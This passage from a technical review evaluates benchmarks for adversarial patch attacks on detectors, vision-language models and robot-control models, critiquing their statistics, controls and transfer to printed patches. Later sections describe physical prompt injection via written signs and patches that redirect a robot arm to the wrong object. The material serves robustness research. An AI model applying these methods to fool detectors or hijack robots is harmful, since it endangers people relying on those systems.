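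The drawback is that an inserted patch is tested only against the effects that someone has programmed. A real printer might dull the one colour that an attack depends on, or a lamp might reflect off the paper. Unless the software imitates these effects, the attack will seem stronger in the test than it would be with a printed patch.

### Pasting without light or distance

In the simplest method, the software replaces some of the photograph's pixels with the patch. Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-Patch*, write this as

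$$x\oplus\delta=(1-\mu)\odot x+\mu\odot\delta$$

where $x$ is the photograph, $\delta$ is the patch and $\mu$ is a mask that equals 1 where the patch goes and 0 elsewhere. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel.

Pintor and colleagues made ten patches, each with a different target class, such as "banana" or "electric guitar". To make the patches work on many models, they optimised each one on three older classifiers at once. They then pasted every patch into the same 5,000 ImageNet photographs and tested 127 classifiers on the resulting 50,000 images. The test is fast because the patches are already optimised, but they call it approximate because an attack optimised on the tested model would measure its robustness more accurately.

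The accuracy of SqueezeNet, one of the three classifiers used to make the patches, fell from 58.0% to 9.4%, and it predicted the target class for 61.0% of the attacked images. The accuracy of MobileNet, which was not used to make the patches, fell from 73.7% to 54.1%, but it predicted the target class only 1.7% of the time. Most of MobileNet's errors were untargeted, and some may have come from the patch covering the object.

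Pintor and colleagues also pasted in random patches. Across models, accuracy with the random patches had a correlation of 0.99 with clean accuracy. With the adversarial patches, the correlation was 0.85, so the adversarial patches affected some models more than their clean accuracy would predict. These correlations don't show how much of MobileNet's drop a random patch would have caused.

Pintor and colleagues' patches are always 50 pixels wide in a 224-pixel-wide image, covering 5% of its area. The software rotates the patches by up to 22.5 degrees and moves them, but never changes their size or brightness. Pintor and colleagues describe them as "readily applicable in the physical world" because the optimisation included rotation and movement. But they tested all 127 models only with patches pasted in by software, so their results don't support that claim.

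### How REAP fits a patch to a road sign

REAP adds perspective and lighting to inserted patches. Hingun and colleagues started with Mapillary Vistas, a collection of 20,000 street photographs from around the world with the objects outlined. They stored separate instructions for positioning and lighting a patch on each of 14,651 traffic signs in 8,433 of these images.

Software can draw a patch of a given size in inches only if it has the sign's real size, which the photograph doesn't show. Hingun and colleagues therefore sorted the signs into 11 groups by shape and size, and gave each group a standard size from the US guidelines for expressways. For example, they treated an octagonal stop sign as 915 mm (36 inches) wide. A 10-inch square patch covers about 9% of that sign, but 23% of the smallest rectangular sign.

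These sizes are estimates, since the photographs come from many countries and even American stop signs can be 24, 36 or 48 inches wide. If REAP treats a 24-inch sign as 36 inches wide, the "10-inch" patch would really be 6.7 inches wide.

The benchmark has two versions. REAP-S uses the 11 groups as its classes, while the main version, REAP, uses the 100 most common specific sign types. A network proposed the classes, and the team manually checked those the software couldn't verify.

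The software finds each sign's position and angle in five steps:

1. It traces the sign's outline.
2. It takes the convex hull, which is the smallest shape without dents that contains the outline. This repairs small errors and gaps where something hides the edge.
3. It fits an ellipse to the hull, or a polygon if the ellipse fits badly.
4. It compares this shape with the sign's predicted class and flags any disagreement for a person to check.
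5. It picks four reference points, which are corners of the polygon or the ends of the ellipse's long and short axes.

These points determine a perspective transform, which maps each point $(x,y)$ on a flat drawing of the sign to a point $(x',y')$ in the photograph:

$$x'=\frac{h_1x+h_2y+h_3}{h_7x+h_8y+1},\qquad y'=\frac{h_4x+h_5y+h_6}{h_7x+h_8y+1}$$

Each reference point gives two equations, so four points are enough to find the eight unknown values of $h$. Triangular signs have only three corners, so REAP uses a simpler affine transform for them. An affine transform keeps parallel lines parallel, so it can't make the far side of a patch look smaller than the near side.

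For the lighting, the software applies one linear formula to every pixel value in the patch $P$:

$$P_{\text{relit}}=\alpha P+\beta,\qquad \beta=q_{0.2},\qquad \alpha=q_{0.8}-q_{0.2}$$

Here $q_{0.2}$ and $q_{0.8}$ are the 20th and 80th percentiles of the sign's pixel values, pooled across all three colour channels. If these are 0.15 and 0.55 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), then $\alpha$ is 0.40, the patch's black becomes 0.15 and its white becomes 0.55.

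Because $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the same for all three channels and the whole patch, the formula can't reproduce the yellow light of a street lamp or a shadow across half the sign. Both values also depend on the sign's design, not only on the light. If more than 80% of a sign's pixel values are close to white, both percentiles will be bright and $\alpha$ will be near zero. The inserted patch would then have almost no contrast, although a real print on the same sign would keep its dark areas. REAP may therefore understate how effective attacks are on mostly white signs.

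After adjusting the patch's lighting, the software applies the perspective transform to both the patch and its mask. It then pastes the patch into the photograph with the same masking formula as ImageNet-Patch. This procedure doesn't account for objects in front of the sign, so the patch would cover a branch that should be in front of it. It also leaves out the printer's colour errors and any blur in the photograph. An attacker can calculate gradients through every step and so optimise a patch for exactly these conditions.

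### What 44 pairs of photographs can validate

To check the rendering, Hingun and colleagues photographed 11 real signs, one from each group, with and without an adversarial patch. They did this in four scenes with different lighting, which gave 44 pairs of photographs. They marked the corners of the signs and patches by hand, rendered each patch onto the photograph of the unpatched sign, and compared the result with the photograph of the real patch.

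The table gives the root mean square error for several methods, along with its standard deviation over the 44 pairs. The position errors appear to be in pixels, and the brightness errors are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| What the method adjusts | Method | Error | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position and shape | Move and resize only | 1.72 | 1.19 |
| Position and shape | Affine | 1.35 | 0.49 |
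| Position and shape | Perspective (used in REAP) | 1.13 | 0.41 |
| Brightness | Percentiles (used in REAP) | 0.110 | 0.034 |
| Brightness | Best polynomial fit | 0.113 | 0.037 |
| Brightness | Best colour transfer | 0.117 | 0.035 |

The perspective transform placed the corners accurately. But people marked the corners of these 44 signs, so the test doesn't include errors in the automatically chosen reference points.

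A brightness error of 0.110 is about 28 steps on the usual 0 to 255 scale. Two other lighting methods had nearly the same error, but the choice of method affects the attack. Faster R-CNN's mean average precision (mAP, where higher means a weaker attack) on patched signs was 53.2% with REAP's percentile method and 49.0% with the colour-transfer method. A difference of 0.007 in brightness error, averaged over only four lighting conditions, is weak evidence for choosing one method over the other.

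The error measure may also favour patches with too little contrast. If the rendered pattern is slightly out of position, bright details fall on dark ones, and fading the whole pattern reduces the error. Using the 5th and 95th percentiles instead of the 20th and 80th gives the patch more contrast and strengthens the attack, lowering Faster R-CNN's mAP from 53.2% to 47.4%. If the true contrast lies between these settings, REAP understates the attack somewhat.

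Hingun and colleagues compared only corner positions and pixel values, and did not report how the detectors responded to the pairs. The most useful question is still open: whether a detector that fails on the real patch also fails on the rendered one. The 44 pairs could provide a rough answer. With the smallest patch, Faster R-CNN failed on about 39% of the signs in REAP-S and 73% in a simpler synthetic test. Out of 44 signs, that would be about 17 and 32 failures, a large enough gap to show which test is closer to the photographs.

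A smaller bias would be hard to detect. For McNemar's test to give a significant result at the 5% level, at least six of the 44 pairs would have to disagree, all in the same direction, which is a difference of 14 percentage points. Even agreement on all 44 would only show that the true rate of disagreement is probably below 6.6%. That bound assumes the pairs are independent, but these came from four scenes.

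### Attack success in REAP and in a simpler test

The main experiments used the detectors Faster R-CNN, YOLOF and DINO, all trained on a different traffic sign dataset. For REAP-S, Hingun and colleagues optimised one white-box patch per group of signs, using 50 of the images, and tested it on the rest. An attack succeeded if the detector recognised the clean sign but missed or misclassified the patched one.

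For comparison, they ran a synthetic test like those in many earlier papers. They placed a drawing of each sign at a random position on a street photograph, rotated it by up to 15 degrees and added a patch. They set the detection thresholds so that each detector missed about the same share of unpatched signs in both tests. The table gives the average attack success rate over the 11 groups, in percent.

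| Patch size | Test | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 inches | Synthetic | 73.1 | 88.6 | 56.9 |
| | REAP-S | 39.2 | 38.9 | 28.0 |
| 10 × 20 inches | Synthetic | 88.3 | 91.1 | 72.6 |
| | REAP-S | 56.1 | 52.8 | 38.4 |
| Two of 10 × 20 inches | Synthetic | 99.6 | 100.0 | 96.4 |
| | REAP-S | 82.0 | 86.1 | 83.5 |

Hingun and colleagues conclude that patch attacks on road signs are less effective than people had believed. This is reasonable for the smallest patch, but the largest pair of patches still succeeded on more than 80% of the signs. For REAP-S, the paper's text gives the increase in missed signs from the smallest patch as 8 to 12 percentage points, but its table implies 23 to 32. In the main version, with 100 types of sign, the increase was 11 to 18 points.

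None of these experiments had a control patch, so the results include the effect of covering the sign. The two largest patches together have 92% of the area of the smallest rectangular sign. A blank sheet of that size would probably hide the sign from a detector too.

The lack of a control also makes one defence result hard to interpret. Hingun and colleagues trained another version of DINO on signs with rendered adversarial patches. In REAP, this version missed 9.4% of unpatched signs but only 1.8% of those with the smallest patch. They suspect it overfitted to some of the patches. It may have learned that a patch usually has a sign underneath, or learned to recognise traces of the rendering. Grey patches would help test the first explanation, and printed patches the second.

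They also conclude that success in the synthetic test doesn't predict success in REAP-S. That is clearly true of the actual rates. In the synthetic test, seven of the 11 groups had a 100% success rate on YOLOF with the smallest patch, but their rates in REAP-S ranged from 25% to 89%.

The paper's detailed figures for the smallest patch suggest that the two rankings of sign groups are similar, although the paper also reports no clear relationship between them. The rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists have the same order, is about 0.87 for Faster R-CNN and 0.85 for YOLOF. Upside-down triangles and large diamonds were the hardest signs to attack in both tests, probably because the same patch covers a smaller share of a large sign. A synthetic test can therefore give a fair idea of which signs are most vulnerable, but not of how often an attack will succeed.

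### Which transforms matter most?

To compare the effects of lighting and perspective, Hingun and colleagues changed one while keeping the other at REAP's normal setting. The table gives each detector's mAP, in percent, on signs with the smallest patch. A lower mAP means a stronger attack.

| Rendering | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 53.2 | 47.4 |
| Affine instead of perspective | 51.1 | 47.2 |
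| Move and resize only | 49.9 | 46.0 |
| No lighting adjustment | 39.3 | 30.6 |

Lighting had a much larger effect than perspective, though the comparison is slightly uneven because the tests removed the lighting adjustment altogether but only simplified the geometry. Even so, pasting patches at full brightness and contrast is likely to make them look too effective.

Hingun and colleagues say synthetic tests overstate attacks because of lighting, but lighting seems to explain less than half of the gap. Leaving out the lighting adjustment raised the attack success rate by 14 points for Faster R-CNN and 23 for YOLOF, while the full gaps between the synthetic test and REAP-S were 34 and 50 points. The rest may come from small, distant signs, or from real signs that look different from the drawings.

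They also added random colour changes and noise during optimisation to make the patches more robust, but this had almost no effect on the number of signs that the detectors missed. These steps may still help with real prints, because REAP's test images don't contain the colour errors that the steps are meant to withstand.

### D-APRICOT's green screens

D-APRICOT, the successor to APRICOT, combines photography with digital insertion. Someone places a green board in a real scene and photographs it, and software replaces the green area with a patch. The photograph records the board's position, so nobody has to estimate where a patch could go.

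According to Armory's documentation, each example has three photographs of the same board from different angles. The development set has 81 examples and the test set has 324, for a total of 1,215 photographs. The boards are diamonds, rectangles or octagons, and the dataset also groups them by size. The targeted attack aims to make a detector report a chosen class where the patch is.

The three angles allow a stricter test than single photographs do. A printed patch has to keep working as the camera moves, so the tester can insert the same patch into each view and count how often it succeeds in all three.

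D-APRICOT has no clean version of each scene, because the photographs contain a bright green board, but a tester can easily insert a grey or shuffled patch as a control. The dataset also has no labels for ordinary background objects, such as cars, so a tester can't use it to check whether a defence damages their detection.

Armory's *Dapricot Baseline Evaluation* gives results for two attacks. Masked PGD repeatedly adjusts the pixels inside the patch area using the model's gradient. Robust DPatch also uses the gradient but optimises the patch over random changes to the image, much like Expectation over Transformation.

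| Attack | Board size | Target success, no defence | Target success, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked PGD | All | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Masked PGD | Small | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Masked PGD | Medium | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Masked PGD | Large | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Robust DPatch | All | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Robust DPatch | Small | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Robust DPatch | Medium | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Robust DPatch | Large | 0.55 | 0.63 |

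Masked PGD's success rate of 0.99 would be alarming for a printed patch, but the baseline page doesn't specify whether either attack was limited to printable colours. If Masked PGD could choose any pixel value, it may have relied on colours or fine details that a printer can't reproduce. Robust DPatch's lower score might be closer to what a printed patch would achieve, or that attack might just be weaker. Running both attacks with the same set of measured printer colours would help distinguish these explanations.

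The page also doesn't explain how the score combines the three angles. If each photograph counts separately, a rate of 0.99 means that at least 97% of the examples succeeded from all three angles. With a rate of 0.56, that share could be anywhere from 0% to 56%.

Colour correction matters here too, because lighting strongly affected the results in REAP. A patch with its original screen colours would look too bright in a dim scene. The dataset's documentation describes no colour correction, so users would have to check the code to see how the software matches a patch to the light. They should also publish a few of the finished images so that others can see whether the patches look realistic.

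### Simulating the whole scene

In a full simulation, the tester adds the pattern to a virtual object before the software renders the image. *Synthetic Dataset Generation for Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Liu, Singh and colleagues, 2022) argues that this is more realistic than changing a finished photograph. The driving simulator CARLA applies the same simulated light, weather and camera to the pattern as to everything around it. For example, a shadow can fall across half of a patch, which REAP's lighting formula can't reproduce.

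Lian and colleagues used CARLA for PADetBench, which covers 48 detectors and 23 attacks designed to hide vehicles, people or traffic signs. For each scene, the software renders a clean version, a version with random noise and versions with the different attacks, all from the same camera position and in the same light. The noise version can serve as a control.

Users can change the weather, the position of the sun, and the camera's distance and angle, and can choose from more than ten environments, 40 vehicles and 40 pedestrians. With 23 attacks and 48 detectors, there are 1,104 pairings to test under each set of conditions. Lian and colleagues ran more than 8,000 evaluations. Running that many tests with printed patches under identical conditions would be practically impossible.

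They describe a physical attack as passing through two transformations:

$$T_{\text{P2D}}\big(T_{\text{D2P}}(\delta)\big)$$

The pattern $\delta$ first goes from digital to physical form ($T_{\text{D2P}}$), which includes printing, and then back to digital form ($T_{\text{P2D}}$) when someone photographs it. CARLA simulates only the second transformation. It loads each pattern as an image file, so the pattern has no printing errors unless the user changes its colours beforehand to imitate them.

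Every version of each scene is simulated, so comparisons between attacks are fair within CARLA but can't show whether the same attack would win on a real street. Lian and colleagues rightly point out that real photographs never match exactly in light and angle. This makes validation harder, but pairs of photographs don't have to match perfectly to reveal a difference of 30 points.

CARLA-GeAR, an earlier tool, also generates datasets for testing models against physical patches, with images that *Car-STAGE* (2025) describes as photorealistic. *Embodied Active Defense* (2024) used one of its scenes, in which adversarial patches appear on roadside billboards, and randomly placed different objects in it to vary the test. The researchers could render the scene with and without the patch and from different viewpoints. The choice of viewpoints was useful because their defence uses several views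 of a scene, which a single photograph can't provide.

*Benchmarking the Physical-world Adversarial Robustness of Vehicle Detection* (2023) splits its CARLA dataset into two parts, one covering vehicles from all sides and the other following particular driving situations over time. It tests only three detectors and three attacks, while PADetBench supports much broader comparisons.

Simulated datasets can still be small. The CARLA object-detection test set in Armory has just 30 images, each with a green area for a patch. The tester controls every setting, but 30 images are too few to estimate success rates precisely.

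### Do digital results predict printed ones?

The evidence from actual prints is limited, but digital tests usually make attacks look stronger. In APRICOT, untargeted success was 32 to 50 percentage points lower in photographs than in digital tests, partly because the photographed patches were smaller. In experiments by Schack and colleagues, digital recolouring made a patch look far more harmful than it was under real lamps. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 adds little certainty. In SCAM, typed words were not a reliable substitute for handwriting on individual photographs, and a test by Shrestha and colleagues was too small to rule out either complete failure or no loss after printing.

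Work on aerial images also raises the question of whether a digital test can at least identify the better of two attacks. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* compares patches on a car's roof with strips laid on the ground around the car. It measures how much each patch lowers the detector's confidence that it has found an object.

The next table shows this reduction for the side street, along with the digital mAP, which was 56.2% without a patch. The physical figures are for two parked cars in the sun. The random patches are controls.

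| Patch | Digital reduction | Digital mAP | Physical reduction, first car | Physical reduction, second car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, on roof | 72.6% | 6.0% | 74.9% | 71.5% |
| Adversarial, around car | 85.5% | 7.5% | 57.1% | 25.2% |
| Random, on roof | 29.1% | 20.0% | – | – |
| Random, around car | 20.7% | 27.3% | – | – |

The strips around the car had the larger effect on confidence in the digital test, but the roof patch did better on both real cars. The paper suggests that the strips depend on careful positioning, which people do less precisely than software. A roof patch also moves with the car, so the camera sees it in the same place.

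This apparent reversal depends on the choice of digital score. In the same digital test, the roof patch lowered mAP slightly more than the strips did, so ranking the attacks by mAP would have picked the one that worked better physically. The physical results also appear to come from the earlier recordings by Du and colleagues, so the digital and physical figures may be for different patches made by the same method. The results cover only two cars in one street, so they are a useful warning but can't establish a general rule.

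The control patches also change the interpretation of the digital results. A random roof patch lowered mAP from 56.2% to 20.0%, and the adversarial one lowered it only further to 6.0%, so the random patch accounts for about 72% of the total drop. For the strips, the figure is 59%. The paper, though, attributes the fall mainly to the optimised patterns. If most of the drop comes from covering the car, a roof patch could stay effective after printing even if the printer spoils much of its pattern.

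None of these experiments tests whether REAP, D-APRICOT or PADetBench predicts the results of real prints. To test that directly, a team would photograph a scene without a patch and then with a printed one. It would insert the same pattern into the clean photograph where the print was, and run the detector on both patched versions. The results would show how often only the digital patch works and how often only the printed one does.

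A small set of such pairs could also correct the result of a large digital test:

$$\hat R_{\text{print}}=R_{\text{digital, all}}+\big(R_{\text{print, pairs}}-R_{\text{digital, pairs}}\big)$$

Each $R$ is a success rate, and $\hat R_{\text{print}}$ is the estimated rate for printed patches over the whole collection. Suppose an attack succeeds on 39% of thousands of digital images. In 44 pairs, five attacks work only digitally and one works only in print, a difference of about 9 points. Subtracting this difference gives a corrected estimate of 30%, with a 95% margin of error of about 11 points, compared with nearly 14 points from the 44 prints alone.

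With 200 pairs and the same proportions, the margin for the corrected estimate would fall to about 5 points. The better the inserted patches imitate the printed ones, the fewer pairs a team needs. The pairs must also represent the full collection, so a team should choose the scenes at random from the same range of places, distances and lighting. REAP's four scenes would be too few, however many signs the team photographed in each.

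## Do fixed attacks still test newer models and robots?

A printed patch is optimised against the models its makers had, which for APRICOT were Faster R-CNN, SSD and RetinaNet. Testing a later model on APRICOT's photographs therefore measures transfer, which is how well a pattern made for one model works on another. It doesn't measure the worst case for the later model, because the patches weren't optimised using that model's gradients.

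### Old shirts and new patches

In October 2026, Liang and colleagues compared six detectors and five VLMs, using some photographs from AdvT-shirt-1K, the collection of photographs of people in adversarial T-shirts. They treated the shirts as ordinary clothes because, in their view, the printed patterns "have no effect" on any of the eleven models. They base this on 41 photographs, each showing one person. Nine models found the person in all 41, one missed one person and another missed two.

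They then optimised a new patch for each model and inserted it digitally into the same photographs. The last column gives the conditional attack success rate, which is calculated only on photographs in which the model still detects the person with a plain grey patch in place.

| Model | People found, old shirt only | Success of new patch |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s (detector) | 41 of 41 | 100.0% |
| YOLO26s (detector) | 41 of 41 | 100.0% |
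| Grounding DINO Tiny (detector) | 41 of 41 | 85.4% |
| RT-DETRv2 (detector) | 41 of 41 | 75.6% |
| Grounding DINO Base (detector) | 41 of 41 | 58.5% |
| YOLO-World (detector) | 41 of 41 | 2.5% |
| InternVL3-2B (VLM) | 40 of 41 | 100.0% |
| PaliGemma 2-3B (VLM) | 41 of 41 | 97.6% |
| LFM2.5-VL-3B (VLM) | 41 of 41 | 14.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B (VLM) | 41 of 41 | 7.5% |
| MiniCPM-V 4.6 (VLM) | 39 of 41 | 2.5% |

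The new patches caused seven of the eleven models to fail on more than half of the photographs. The old photographs couldn't separate YOLO11s from YOLO-World, because both scored perfectly on the old shirts, but the new patches made one of them fail every time and the other almost never.

These photographs have no clean counterparts, but counterparts would only help to explain the three misses. If a model finds the person, the shirt hasn't hidden them. The results still don't rule out an effect, because the shirts may have lowered the detectors' confidence without pushing it below the threshold. Even for a model with no misses, 41 photographs are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 7%. That figure assumes the photographs are independent, although they show at most nine different shirts.

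Age may not fully explain the contrast between the old and new patterns. The old patterns were printed on shirts and photographed, while the new patches were tested only digitally. Some of the shirts may also have been ineffective from the start, since their makers were still refining the attack while they collected the photographs. Running the same 41 photographs through one of the detectors the shirts were designed to fool would test this. Inserting the old patterns digitally, or printing the new ones, would show how much of the gap comes from printing.

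### Why a high score is weak evidence

Let $F$ be the finished patches in a dataset and $P$ all the patches that an attacker could make within the same limits on size and colour. If $R(f,p)$ is the success rate of patch $p$ against model $f$, then

$$\max_{p\in P}R(f,p)\ \ge\ \max_{p\in F}R(f,p)$$

because every patch in $F$ is also in $P$. If an old patch works, the model is definitely vulnerable. If all the old patches fail, the left side could still be anything up to 100%, as it was for YOLO11s in the digital test.

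A newly optimised patch may also fall short of the maximum. For instance, the attack was poorly suited to Qwen3-VL-2B's output format, so that model's 7.5% is a lower bound too, though more informative than a score on old shirts.

A patch can lose some of its effect on the same model when the request is worded differently. For InternVL3-2B, three other wordings lowered the patch's success rate from 57.7% to between 28.0% and 45.9%. People building a dataset of finished patches can't know how future users will phrase their requests.

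### Defences that arrive after the attack

The problem is worse for defences. For example, APRICOT's patches predate SAC, so their makers could not have designed them to evade it. A real attacker who knew about SAC would look for a patch that it fails to detect.

An adaptive attack tests this by including the defence in the optimisation. If $d$ is the defence and $f\circ d$ is the model running on the defence's output, the two kinds of test use different patches:

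$$p_{\text{fixed}}=\arg\max_{p}R(f,p),\qquad p_{\text{adaptive}}=\arg\max_{p}R(f\circ d,\,p)$$

The tester passes each patched image through the defence at every optimisation step and adjusts the patch based on the final output. Some defences include a step with no useful gradient, such as a yes/no decision to black out a region. The tester then has to replace that step with a smooth approximation during optimisation, but measure success against the real defence. Testers should also check that the attack works by enlarging the patch until it covers most of the object. If success doesn't rise towards 100%, the optimisation has probably failed.

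More images don't solve this problem. *The Unseen Adversaries*, for example, contains 40,000 patched images for developing defences and 48,000 with both a patch and added noise, but all of them use the same ten patches from 2023. The noise tests whether a defence can cope with poor image quality, not whether it can withstand an attacker who adapts to it.

The same is true of defences against misleading text. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) suppresses the parts of CLIP that respond to written words. Its tests include two sets of photographs from 2022, of 110 and 171 images, that show everyday objects with sticky notes. It also uses generated images with seven kinds of lettering that earlier datasets lacked, including neon signs and engraved metal plates. These test unfamiliar lettering well, but an adaptive test would search for the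 wording or lettering that gets past this particular defence.

A low attack success rate on APRICOT is a reasonable first requirement for a defence, but it doesn't show that the defence is secure, because adaptive attacks can get past many existing defences.

### What fixed photographs are still good for

Testing another model on a shared set of fixed photographs takes minutes and requires no printing. The photographs also include the effects of real ink, light and cameras, which a new digital patch lacks.

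Fixed attacks also reflect what a realistic attacker could do. Most people who want to avoid a camera can't optimise a pattern against the model behind it, but they could print a published one. The table shows which claims a fixed dataset can support.

| Claim | Are fixed photographs enough? |
|---|---|
| The model fails on this attack | Yes, with clean counterparts and control patches |
| The new version of a model is no worse than the old one on known attacks | Yes, if both versions run on the same photographs |
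| One defence beats another on patches made before either existed | Yes, with a paired test |
| The model resists patterns copied from publications | Partly; the set needs many patterns that still fool the models they were made for |
| The model resists someone who can optimise a patch against it | No; this needs new patches for that model |
| The defence resists someone who knows how it works | No; this needs an adaptive attack |

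Dataset makers can keep a dataset useful for longer by releasing the code that generated the patches as well as the photographs. They should also preserve a working copy of each model they attacked. If a new model resists the attacks, a tester can then run the original model on the same photographs to check whether the attack still works in that software set-up. Photographs of green boards are also a partial solution, because they let a tester insert a new patch for each model.

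A small test of new printed patches can complement the old photographs. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) uses printed patches 24 cm square and repeats the test 20 times at each combination of distance and angle. Twenty repeats are enough to detect a large effect but not to measure it precisely. If ten succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 27% to 73%.

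### Misleading text and current vision-language models

Handwritten words should carry over to newer models differently from optimised patches, because they aren't designed for a particular model. A note with the word "taxi" on it can mislead any model that can read it. Models that read better could even be more vulnerable, since the weakest models in SCAM were barely affected, probably because they couldn't read the notes. The two kinds of attack are also not entirely separate. Liang and colleagues noticed that the patches they optimised against VLMs contained shapes resembling text, while those for detectors had fine, repetitive patterns.

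SCAM was still a standard reference in 2026. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), which tests misleading stickers on a household robot, calls SCAM the largest real-world dataset of its kind. It also justifies using physical stickers by citing SCAM's claim that typed attacks closely mirror handwritten ones, but SCAM's own paired results support that claim only loosely.

Several other papers from 2026 study prompt injection, in which the text gives the model an instruction instead of naming a wrong object. *Extended to Reality* (2026) places such text on real objects and photographs them for models that process images and text. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier method, SceneTAP, which fits the wording, lettering and position of its text to the scene, and reports that this text still works when printed and photographed. The paper also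 argues that many existing attacks depend on the user's question, which an attacker who puts up a sign can't know in advance. A dataset for these attacks should therefore include several questions for each scene.

*Devil in the Lens* (2026) studies attacks that use text seen through wearable devices. Its digital test has 600 images, 100 for each of six aims, such as sending the user the wrong way or making stairs seem safe. The images come from existing collections and web searches, and separate physical experiments test whether the attacks still work in real viewing conditions. The paper also compares its best prompts with lower-scoring ones from the same candidate pool. This is a useful control because both put text in the image and differ only in wording.

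A photographed dataset for testing attacks that use written instructions needs slightly different versions of each scene than those in SCAM. A blank sign would show the effect of the sign itself, and a harmless sentence in the same lettering would show the effect of adding any text. The tester also has to decide whether to count an attack as successful only when the model follows the instruction or whenever it gives a wrong answer.

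That decision can change the result completely, as *REDPHYS* (Lou, Zheng and Zhao, 2026) inadvertently shows. It tested 13 VLMs on 832 scenes from areas such as driving and robotics. Each attacked image was generated once, without access to the tested models, and reused for all of them. With twelve attack methods, this produced 129,792 results, which would have been impractical with a separate attack for each model. All the images are digital edits, so the test doesn't include printing or photography.

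Lou and colleagues count any wrong answer as a success for the attacker. PhysPatch, which changes only selected regions and so most resembles a patch, has an average success rate of 33.0%. But the models were also wrong on an average of 32.9% of the unaltered scenes, so the attack barely changed the average error rate. For Cosmos-Reason1-7B, the error rate was 40.1% with the attack and 40.4% without it. As with the old shirts, this doesn't show that the models would resist a patch optimised against them.

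Even attacks that appear to work need to be compared with a baseline. Blending the scene with a picture of the attacker's target, without any optimisation, gave an error rate of 44.8%. The strongest optimised image attack reached 54.6%, and three others scored below the blend.

### Why a robot needs whole trials

A vision-language-action model (VLA) controls a robot. It takes camera images and an instruction such as "pick up the orange", produces a short series of movements, then repeats the process with a new image. If a patch changes the first movement, it also changes the camera's next view. A set of stored photographs can't include those later views, because they depend on how the robot reacts to the patch.

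In *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe one simulated scene in which they optimised three patterns on recorded images to make the robot do a different task. On those images, the three patterns produced movements closer to the attacker's goal than a pattern from their TRACO method, which runs the robot repeatedly during optimisation. But when the robot carried out the task, only the TRACO pattern succeeded. In this example, accuracy on recorded images did not reliably indicate what the robot would do.

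Success is therefore measured over a whole trial, from the starting position to the end of the attempt. Each trial gives one result, however many frames the camera records.

### Eight successes out of fifteen

Ye and colleagues also tested printed patches on a real robot arm, with 15 trials in each condition. Without a patch, the arm picked up a toy bee in all 15 trials when told to, and a watch in 14 of 15. The patches, placed on the wall, were meant to make the arm pick up the watch when it was told to pick up the bee. This happened in 8 of 15 trials with TRACO's patch and 4 of 15 with the patch from an earlier method.

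They suggest that the higher rate shows the benefit of their method. With so few trials, the difference could easily be chance. If the 12 successes in 30 trials were divided at random between the two patches, the split would be at least this uneven about 26% of the time (two-sided Fisher's exact test). The 95% confidence intervals are 27% to 79% for TRACO and 8% to 55% for the earlier method. If the true rates were 8/15 and 4/15, an 80% chance of detecting the difference would require between 50 and 60 trials per patch.

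The evidence that TRACO's patch had some effect is much stronger. The arm picked up the watch instead of the bee in 8 of 15 trials with the patch and in none of 15 without one, which gives a p-value of about 0.002. With the earlier method's patch, it did so in 4 of 15 trials, and the same comparison gives a p-value of 0.10. These calculations assume that the trials are independent. They also cover only two patterns and one pair of tasks, so even a clear difference would not show that one method is generally better.

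Ye and colleagues report no printed control patch. This matters less than in many tests, because a random pattern is unlikely to make a robot complete a different task. In their simulations, random-noise patches did so in at most 1.6% of trials on average.

### When any failure counts as success

A control is essential if the attack only has to make the robot fail. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) defines attack success rate as the share of trials in which the robot doesn't complete its task. By this definition, the VLA model OpenVLA had an attack success rate of 23.5% in simulation with no patch and 39.5% with a harmless one. One earlier attack scored 42.3%, only about three points more than the harmless patch. The paper's own attack reached 86.0% under the same limits on access to the model, so most of its effect came from the patch's pattern.

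They also measure the share of movements that match the one the attacker wanted, which helps distinguish control of the robot from general disruption. In a test on a real arm, the arm stopped when they put a printed patch in view, resumed when they took it away, and stopped again when they put it back. This is good evidence that the patch caused the change in that trial, but it can't show how often the attack works. Inserting a harmless print in the same way would show whether any new object makes the arm stop.

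In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) optimised a patch on one robot-control model, FastWAM, then tested it unchanged on four others. They ran 400 simulated trials in each condition, with ten starting positions for each of 40 tasks. The table gives the share of tasks completed, and its last column is the result for the random patch minus the result for the optimised one.

| Model | No patch | Random patch | Optimised patch | Effect of the pattern, in points |
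|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM (used for optimisation) | 95.50% | 62.25% | 32.50% | 29.75 |
| LaWAM | 99.00% | 92.25% | 36.75% | 55.50 |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.50% | 86.00% | 38.75% | 47.25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.25% | 87.50% | 50.00% | 37.50 |
| π0 | 93.00% | 76.25% | 26.00% | 50.25 |

The random patch alone caused more than half of FastWAM's total drop. These results are for patches under an object the robot has to handle, and position mattered a great deal. When Liu and colleagues moved the optimised patch to three other places on the table, FastWAM completed 73% to 86% of its tasks, more than with a random patch under the object.

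### Do patches for robots age as well?

The patch had a larger effect on all four other models in the table than on FastWAM, which is a counterexample to the idea that fixed patches soon become useless. But those four models already existed when the patch was made, and they performed the same simulated tasks, so the test doesn't show how the patch would affect a later generation of models.

By contrast, Ye and colleagues' simulated patches mostly failed when moved to a variant of the same model that receives extra information about the robot's position and doesn't write out its reasoning. The attack success rate fell from 72.8% to 12.0% on the object layouts used for optimisation, and from 53.6% to 8.0% on new layouts. Paraphrasing the instruction had a similar effect on the original model, reducing the rate from 72.8% to 19.6% on the layouts used for optimisation.

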